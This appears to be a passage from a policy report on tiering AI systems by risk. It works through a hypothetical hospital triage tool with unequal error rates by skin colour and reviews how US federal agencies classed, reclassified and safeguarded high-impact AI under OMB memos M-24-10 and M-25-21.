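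The blood tests are better than every other option for both groups. If each test costs €50, the hospital pays €200,000 a year to prevent 14 serious harms, or about €14,300 per harm. That cost is far from grossly disproportionate. The original gap between the groups fails the necessity test, because the blood tests let the hospital get the tool's benefits with much less inequality.

### Can lives saved justify unequal error?

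The hospital in this example has an easy solution, but real hospitals may not. Suppose the blood tests were unavailable and the only remaining options were the thresholds of 60 and 50 for everyone.

The argument for keeping the threshold at 60 is that four fewer people a year die or suffer lasting harm, and each of them matters equally, whatever their skin colour. Making one group worse off just to narrow a gap helps nobody. Going back to nurses alone would be even worse than changing the threshold, since it would cause 42 additional serious harms, two of them among the patients the hospital wanted to protect.

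Moving the threshold to 50 raises the risk for each patient with lighter skin by two in every 1,000 emergencies and lowers it for each patient with darker skin by four in 1,000. A patient with darker skin therefore gains twice as much as a patient with lighter skin loses, and also starts with three times the risk. The total goes up only because the group with lighter skin is four times as large.

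Porter and colleagues judge a decision by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and their test gives this view some support. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks what people could justify to one another, and on John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose without knowing their own place in society. Someone behind the veil who cared only about their average risk would choose 60, since it causes fewer serious harms overall. Someone who cared most about the worst possible position would choose 50, or the separate threshold if the law allowed it.

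At 60, the tool may also fail to meet two of Porter and colleagues' other conditions. Patients with darker skin bear risk and get only a minimal benefit of two fewer serious harms a year. The tool also raises their relative risk from 1.25 to 3, although they already had worse care, which arguably entrenches an inequality.

Saving lives can probably justify some unequal error rates between groups, but only if every group is safer than it would be without the system, and the organisation has looked seriously for a less unequal option and keeps looking. If the system made one group less safe, the organisation would be sacrificing that group's safety for everyone else's, and a larger total benefit seems a poor justification to offer the people in that group.

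Discrimination law may also be stricter than this ethical argument. A hospital that has shown that its AI system saves lives on balance has a strong legitimate aim, but it still has to show that the unequal effect was necessary to achieve that aim.

### The tier and its evidence

Under the invented floors, the triage tool is in tier 3 both because patients can die and because the unequal treatment is serious and hard to reverse. Its good average result does not lower the tier. The tool is high-risk under the AI Act because the Act lists this use, whichever threshold the hospital chooses.

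The safety floor requires separate tests for patients with lighter and darker skin, and a small trial would not be enough. A trial of 10,000 patients would include about 2,000 people with darker skin, of whom 100 would have an emergency. If the tool missed nine of those emergencies, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. With 90 misses among 1,000 emergencies in this group, the range narrows to about 7% to 11%. The hospital could get that many cases from stored records or by working with other hospitals.

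If an oximeter read too high and nobody took a blood sample, the stored record may not show that the patient had an emergency. The tool would then appear correct even though it missed that patient. The test should therefore include enough patients with blood measurements, chosen the same way in both groups.

For the rights floor, the hospital has to record which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. Patients with darker skin should be able to comment while the hospital can still change the plan. The independent reviewers need to see the table with all the options, because from the chosen option alone they could not tell that a blood test would have prevented ten of the 18 serious harms in the group at greatest risk.

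The person who approves the tool should also set limits for each group in advance. With the blood tests, the hospital could require that nurses take over the ranking if the tool misses more than 6% of emergencies in either group over a year. That limit leaves some room above the 4% expected for patients with darker skin but is well below the 10% that nurses would miss. A single 6% limit for all patients combined would be too weak, because a tool that missed 2.5% of emergencies in patients with lighter skin could miss up to 20% in patients with darker skin and still meet it.

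## Who checks the tier and when it is reopened

The organisation that chooses an AI system's tier is usually the one that pays for the tests and reviews a high tier requires and bears the delays. A hospital that rates its own triage tool therefore has a reason to rate it too low, even if nobody there means to deceive anyone. EU providers have the same conflict of interest when they exempt a listed system from the high-risk tier. The best evidence of how organisations rate their own systems comes from US federal agencies, because most of them have to publish lists of their AI systems and state which are in the top tier.

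### Risk hacking

A company can game a risk assessment without reporting false figures by choosing whichever defensible interpretation of risk suits it best. For example, it can report the likelihood of an error per decision instead of per year, or test so few cases that it finds no errors.

A regulator can remove the reward for testing too little by asking companies for the upper limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Suppose a system makes a serious error in one case in 500. A company that tests 50 cases will probably find no errors, but the upper limit on its error rate is still about 6%. A company that tests 1,000 cases and finds two errors has an upper limit of about 0.6%, so it gets the better figure even though it found errors. Gasiola and colleagues describe upper limits as the cautious choice. They also note that measurement costs burden small and medium-sized companies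 most, which a regulator could help by providing shared test data.

If a tier depends on a vague phrase, an organisation can do risk hacking without statistics by reading the phrase narrowly. This has been the main issue in the United States.

### One class instead of two

The White House's Office of Management and Budget wrote both US schemes. Its *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, created two classes, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, with extra duties for rights-impacting AI. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 and merged the two classes into "high-impact" AI.

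| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents of the impact assessment | Purpose and expected benefit; risks, possible failures and the people most affected; quality of the data | Purpose and expected benefit; quality of the data and model; effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties; schedule for reassessment; costs; an independent reviewer's comments; signature of the person accepting the risk |
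| When the agency must not use the AI | If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks | If it cannot properly mitigate the risks |
| Discrimination | For rights-impacting AI, test for significant performance gaps between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | Describe planned measures against expected harms, such as unlawful discrimination |
| Notice | Public notice for both classes, and individual notice of adverse decisions for rights-impacting AI | No equivalent duty |
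| Choosing a human instead | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | No equivalent duty |
| Appeals | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Affected people | For rights-impacting AI, consult affected communities | Offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Review | At least once a year and after significant modifications | On the agency's own schedule and after significant modifications |

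The 2025 list for the impact assessment is longer, partly because it includes the independent review, which the 2024 memo required separately. But the merger dropped the duty to test for gaps between groups. An agency with a triage tool could now meet the testing requirement with an overall miss rate and never find out that the tool misses more emergencies in patients with darker skin. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes a move from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterwards, but remedies do little for patients who cannot discover the gap.

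The case for the merger is that agencies have only one decision to make. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that this would probably be "significantly easier". Staff no longer have to argue about whether a medical tool affects safety, rights or both, and people harmed by a safety system now have the same claim to an appeal as everyone else. The budget office could have gained these advantages without dropping the test for gaps. It could have created one class and required the test for every high-impact system, or for those that could cause a serious rights harm.

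### The "principal basis" test

Under both memos, the main test is whether the AI's output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects on rights or safety. Both also list uses that agencies must presume are covered, such as medical diagnosis and police use of face recognition. The 2024 presumption applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The 2025 presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis, so an agency can more easily argue that a listed use falls outside it.

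Sorelle Friedler, who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it can be hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of the process. Her test would be clearer but would cover many more systems, including a search engine a caseworker uses to find a regulation.

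### What agencies reported

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Almost half of the 445 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies put another 110 in a separate category for uses presumed to be high-impact but judged not to be.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the share of AI uses in the top tier fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025. The drop is weak evidence that agencies were avoiding the label. NASA listed 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it began including research projects, and only one of them was high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

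Brookings also matched individual uses across the two years. Of 207 that agencies had classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 stayed in the top tier under the new test in 2025 and 32 did not. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, where mistakes can be serious. Eight other uses moved up.

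The record on safeguards is worse. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from the government's file, lists 37 high-impact uses with a completed impact assessment, 91 with one in progress and 317 with no answer. Only 16 have an established appeal process. Agencies that gave no answer may still have acted, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires these answers only for fully deployed systems. Brookings' figure is more useful because it covers only deployed high-impact uses, more than 85% of which lacked some of the required information.

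### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to their high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened.

| Agency | What it did or reported |
| --- | --- |
| Labor | Reported that it had applied all the safeguards to its one high-impact use and had paused or ended any use that fell short |
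| Veterans Affairs | Answered the safeguard questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but listed the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one of its three high-impact uses and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact |
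| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system and had not yet met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update at the time |

The government-wide file lists 37 completed assessments, but Veterans Affairs reported safeguards for more than twice that many uses. The file probably does not include the department's update, so the count of 37 is likely too low.

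The Department of Homeland Security matters most here because it uses AI for face recognition and immigration enforcement. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that in January the department had 51 active high-impact uses, and 46 others that it had presumed were high-impact but judged were not. One of the high-impact uses was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. Officers had used it since May 2025, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had still not finished the app's impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

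The department published its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that it had generally filled in the missing safeguard information, but had also made other changes:

- Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards.
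- The department removed the label from a visa database tool, explaining that officers use it only as an advanced search function.
- ICE moved a licence plate tool back to the pilot stage, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard answers, all of which had read "in-progress".
- ICE retired two high-impact tools, one that scored how likely noncitizens were to abscond and one that screened résumés.
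- The Transportation Security Administration added the high-impact label to a screening tool.

In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

### What a lower label cannot prove

An agency may lower a label because it has corrected a mistake, changed how it uses the system, or wants to avoid the safeguards. The inventory can look the same in all three cases. The Department of Energy was probably right about Copilot if laboratory staff mostly use it to draft documents. The traveller identity tool is harder to judge because the agency gave no reason and deleted the information that might have helped.

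A written reason is not enough to show that a system is in the right tier, because it usually describes how staff are supposed to use the system. Homeland Security argued that ELITE, a Palantir tool that finds addresses for deportation officers, is not high-impact because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data". But a wrong address could send officers to a stranger's home.

An agency could test how much staff rely on a system's output by mixing in some results that it knows are wrong. Officers who catch 45 of 50 false face matches are clearly using their own judgement, but if they catch only five, the software is making most of the decisions, even if the agency's stated reason says otherwise. Agreement rates alone are less informative, because officers who use their own judgement will also agree with a system that is nearly always right.

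Retiring a system also proves little. ICE retired an absconding score it had used since 2019, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings could only guess that the score had not helped in the way ICE intended.

### When human review lowers the tier

In August 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that, for this to apply, an official must independently review the supporting data, evaluate the reasoning and adopt the result. OPM thinks agencies have been too cautious and that combining AI with human judgement leads to better decisions. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that an AI's summary and recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job.

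The condition is sensible, but agencies will find it hardest to meet where AI saves the most time. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a post, AI ranks them, and an official carefully reads the top 50 applications. The official can justify the choice among those 50, but rejected the other 1,950 applicants solely because of the ranking. Reading every application for ten minutes would take about 333 hours, which is the work the agency wanted to avoid.

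Agencies can also lose their reviewers. In October, Will (2026) reported that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture had concluded that cuts made keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable". If an agency keeps a system out of the top tier because someone reviews its output, it should reconsider the tier as soon as that person no longer has time to do so.

### Three ways around the safeguards

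M-25-21 gives agencies three lawful ways to use an AI system without all of its seven minimum practices.

| | Who decides | What the agency can skip | Who has to be told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | One or more practices | The budget office within 30 days, and the public through a summary |
| Decision that a presumed use is not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official" | All seven | The chief AI officer, the budget office if it asks, and the public through a summary |
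| Pilot of limited scale and duration | The chief AI officer | All seven, except where they are practicable | Participants, when possible |

Waivers have the strictest controls, and agencies rarely use them. A chief AI officer must show in writing that the waived practice would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. One of the few waivers FedScoop found was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the Department of Energy had not classed the tool as high-impact.

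Both memos allow waivers on the same two grounds, although Langevin argues that the 2025 memo made them easier to get. Agencies probably have little need for waivers because reclassifying a system exempts it from all seven practices with less effort, so strict limits on waivers achieve little if reclassification stays easy. M-24-10 controlled reclassification better because only the chief AI officer could rule that a presumed use was outside the top tier, and the officer had to document a risk assessment and report the decision within 30 days.

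### Which checks work?

Sign-off by a named official makes one person answerable. Under M-25-21, the person accepting the risk must sign the impact assessment, and the agency must first show them the independent reviewer's comments, so they cannot easily claim later that nobody warned them. But these rules apply only after an agency has classed a use as high-impact. No independent reviewer has to examine a decision that a use is *not* high-impact, even though the conflict of interest is strongest there. Chief AI officers are supposed to both promote AI and control its risks, and Langevin notes that some also have unrelated duties.

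Registering exempted systems gives reviewers a list of the decisions most worth checking. The EU requires providers to register these systems, and the US has a similar list of 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but judged not to be. If 22 of those 110 decisions were wrong, a reviewer who checked 20 at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one error. This would take fairly little work, and agencies would know that someone might examine any exemption.

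Publishing assessments lets outsiders look for problems. Because the earlier version was public, FedScoop could report that Customs and Border Protection had deleted its answers. But US agencies publish short answers about their assessments, while Canadian departments publish their answers to the full questionnaire. Friedler found that some agencies gave less information for 2025 than for 2024. US agencies are allowed to withhold details that the law protects, but not to withhold information to avoid embarrassment.

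None of these checks works for a system that an agency leaves off its inventory. The Small Business Administration was testing a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers told the agency's inspector general that the model was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and found that the pilot was missing from the inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Under M-25-21, agencies must presume that both loans and fraud detection are high-impact uses.

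An outside reviewer can also judge the quality of assessments, which a count of completed ones doesn't show. GAO examined federal agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure and found that none measured both how bad the harm could be and how likely it was.

Outside review is the strongest check because the reviewer gains nothing from a low tier and can ask for evidence. It is also slow and expensive, and inspectors general can usually only recommend changes, though the Small Business Administration accepted all six recommendations it received. A small audit budget is probably best spent checking a random sample of exempted systems and searching contracts for systems that agencies have not listed.

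### What should reopen a tier?

A tier that was correct when assigned can later become wrong. M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" as a change to a system or its context that makes earlier evaluations misleading. After such a change, an agency must reassess a high-impact system and any waiver it has granted. M-24-10 also required agencies to reassess uses they had ruled out of the top tier, but M-25-21 only allows them to. These uses do not need an impact assessment, so they may not have a schedule for reassessment either, and a harmless system can become dangerous without anyone having to review it.

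An organisation can avoid this by deciding in advance which changes will reopen the tier.

| Change | Example | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New use | Staff start asking a chatbot that explains loan rules which applications to refuse | The tier, as if the system were new |
| Model update | The supplier replaces the model in a translation tool | Results of the same tests on both versions, for each group |
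| More users | A pilot in one office expands to the whole country | The number of people harmed per year, and whether the new users differ from the old ones |
| Incident | Police arrest someone because of a false face match | Whether the severity rating was too low, and who else was affected |
| Drift | Errors increase although nobody has changed the software | Recent data and error rates |
| Less human review | An office loses half its caseworkers | How many wrong outputs staff still catch |

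The tier should be reopened whenever a system is put to a new use or allowed to do more without approval. Boeing made its 737 MAX software more powerful but kept the old risk grade, with disastrous consequences.

Model updates are too frequent for a full assessment each time. An organisation can instead agree on the tests and limits beforehand, as the FDA does for planned changes to medical devices. It would then reopen the tier only if an update fails a test or adds a new function.

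M-25-21 does not define "limited scale and duration", so a pilot can keep growing while remaining exempt. An agency could guard against this by setting numeric limits, such as 500 people and six months, and requiring a decision on the tier before the pilot exceeds either one.

An incident can be strong evidence about severity but weak evidence about likelihood. If assessors thought a delay was the worst possible outcome and someone is then seriously injured, they underestimated the severity. But if they expected an average of one serious injury every ten years, there was about a 10% chance of at least one in the first year. The organisation should investigate, but a single injury does not prove that the estimated likelihood was too low.

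Drift is the easiest change to miss because nobody decides to make it. It can happen when fraudsters change their methods or a new group of people starts applying for loans. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants. Each month the agency investigates applicants chosen without regard to the model's predictions, and 400 of them turn out to be honest. The agency should expect about eight wrong flags among those 400. If it reopens the tier after any month with 15 or more, it will have a false alarm about once every five years while the error rate stays at 2%. If the rate doubles to 4%, the agency has nearly a two-thirds chance of noticing in the first month and about an 87% chance within two.

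This rule uses the total number of wrong flags across all applicants, so the agency also needs a sample from each group the model might treat differently. If only 20 of the 400 are recent immigrants, the model could wrongly flag a quarter of them and add only about five wrong flags to the monthly total, which would often stay below 15.
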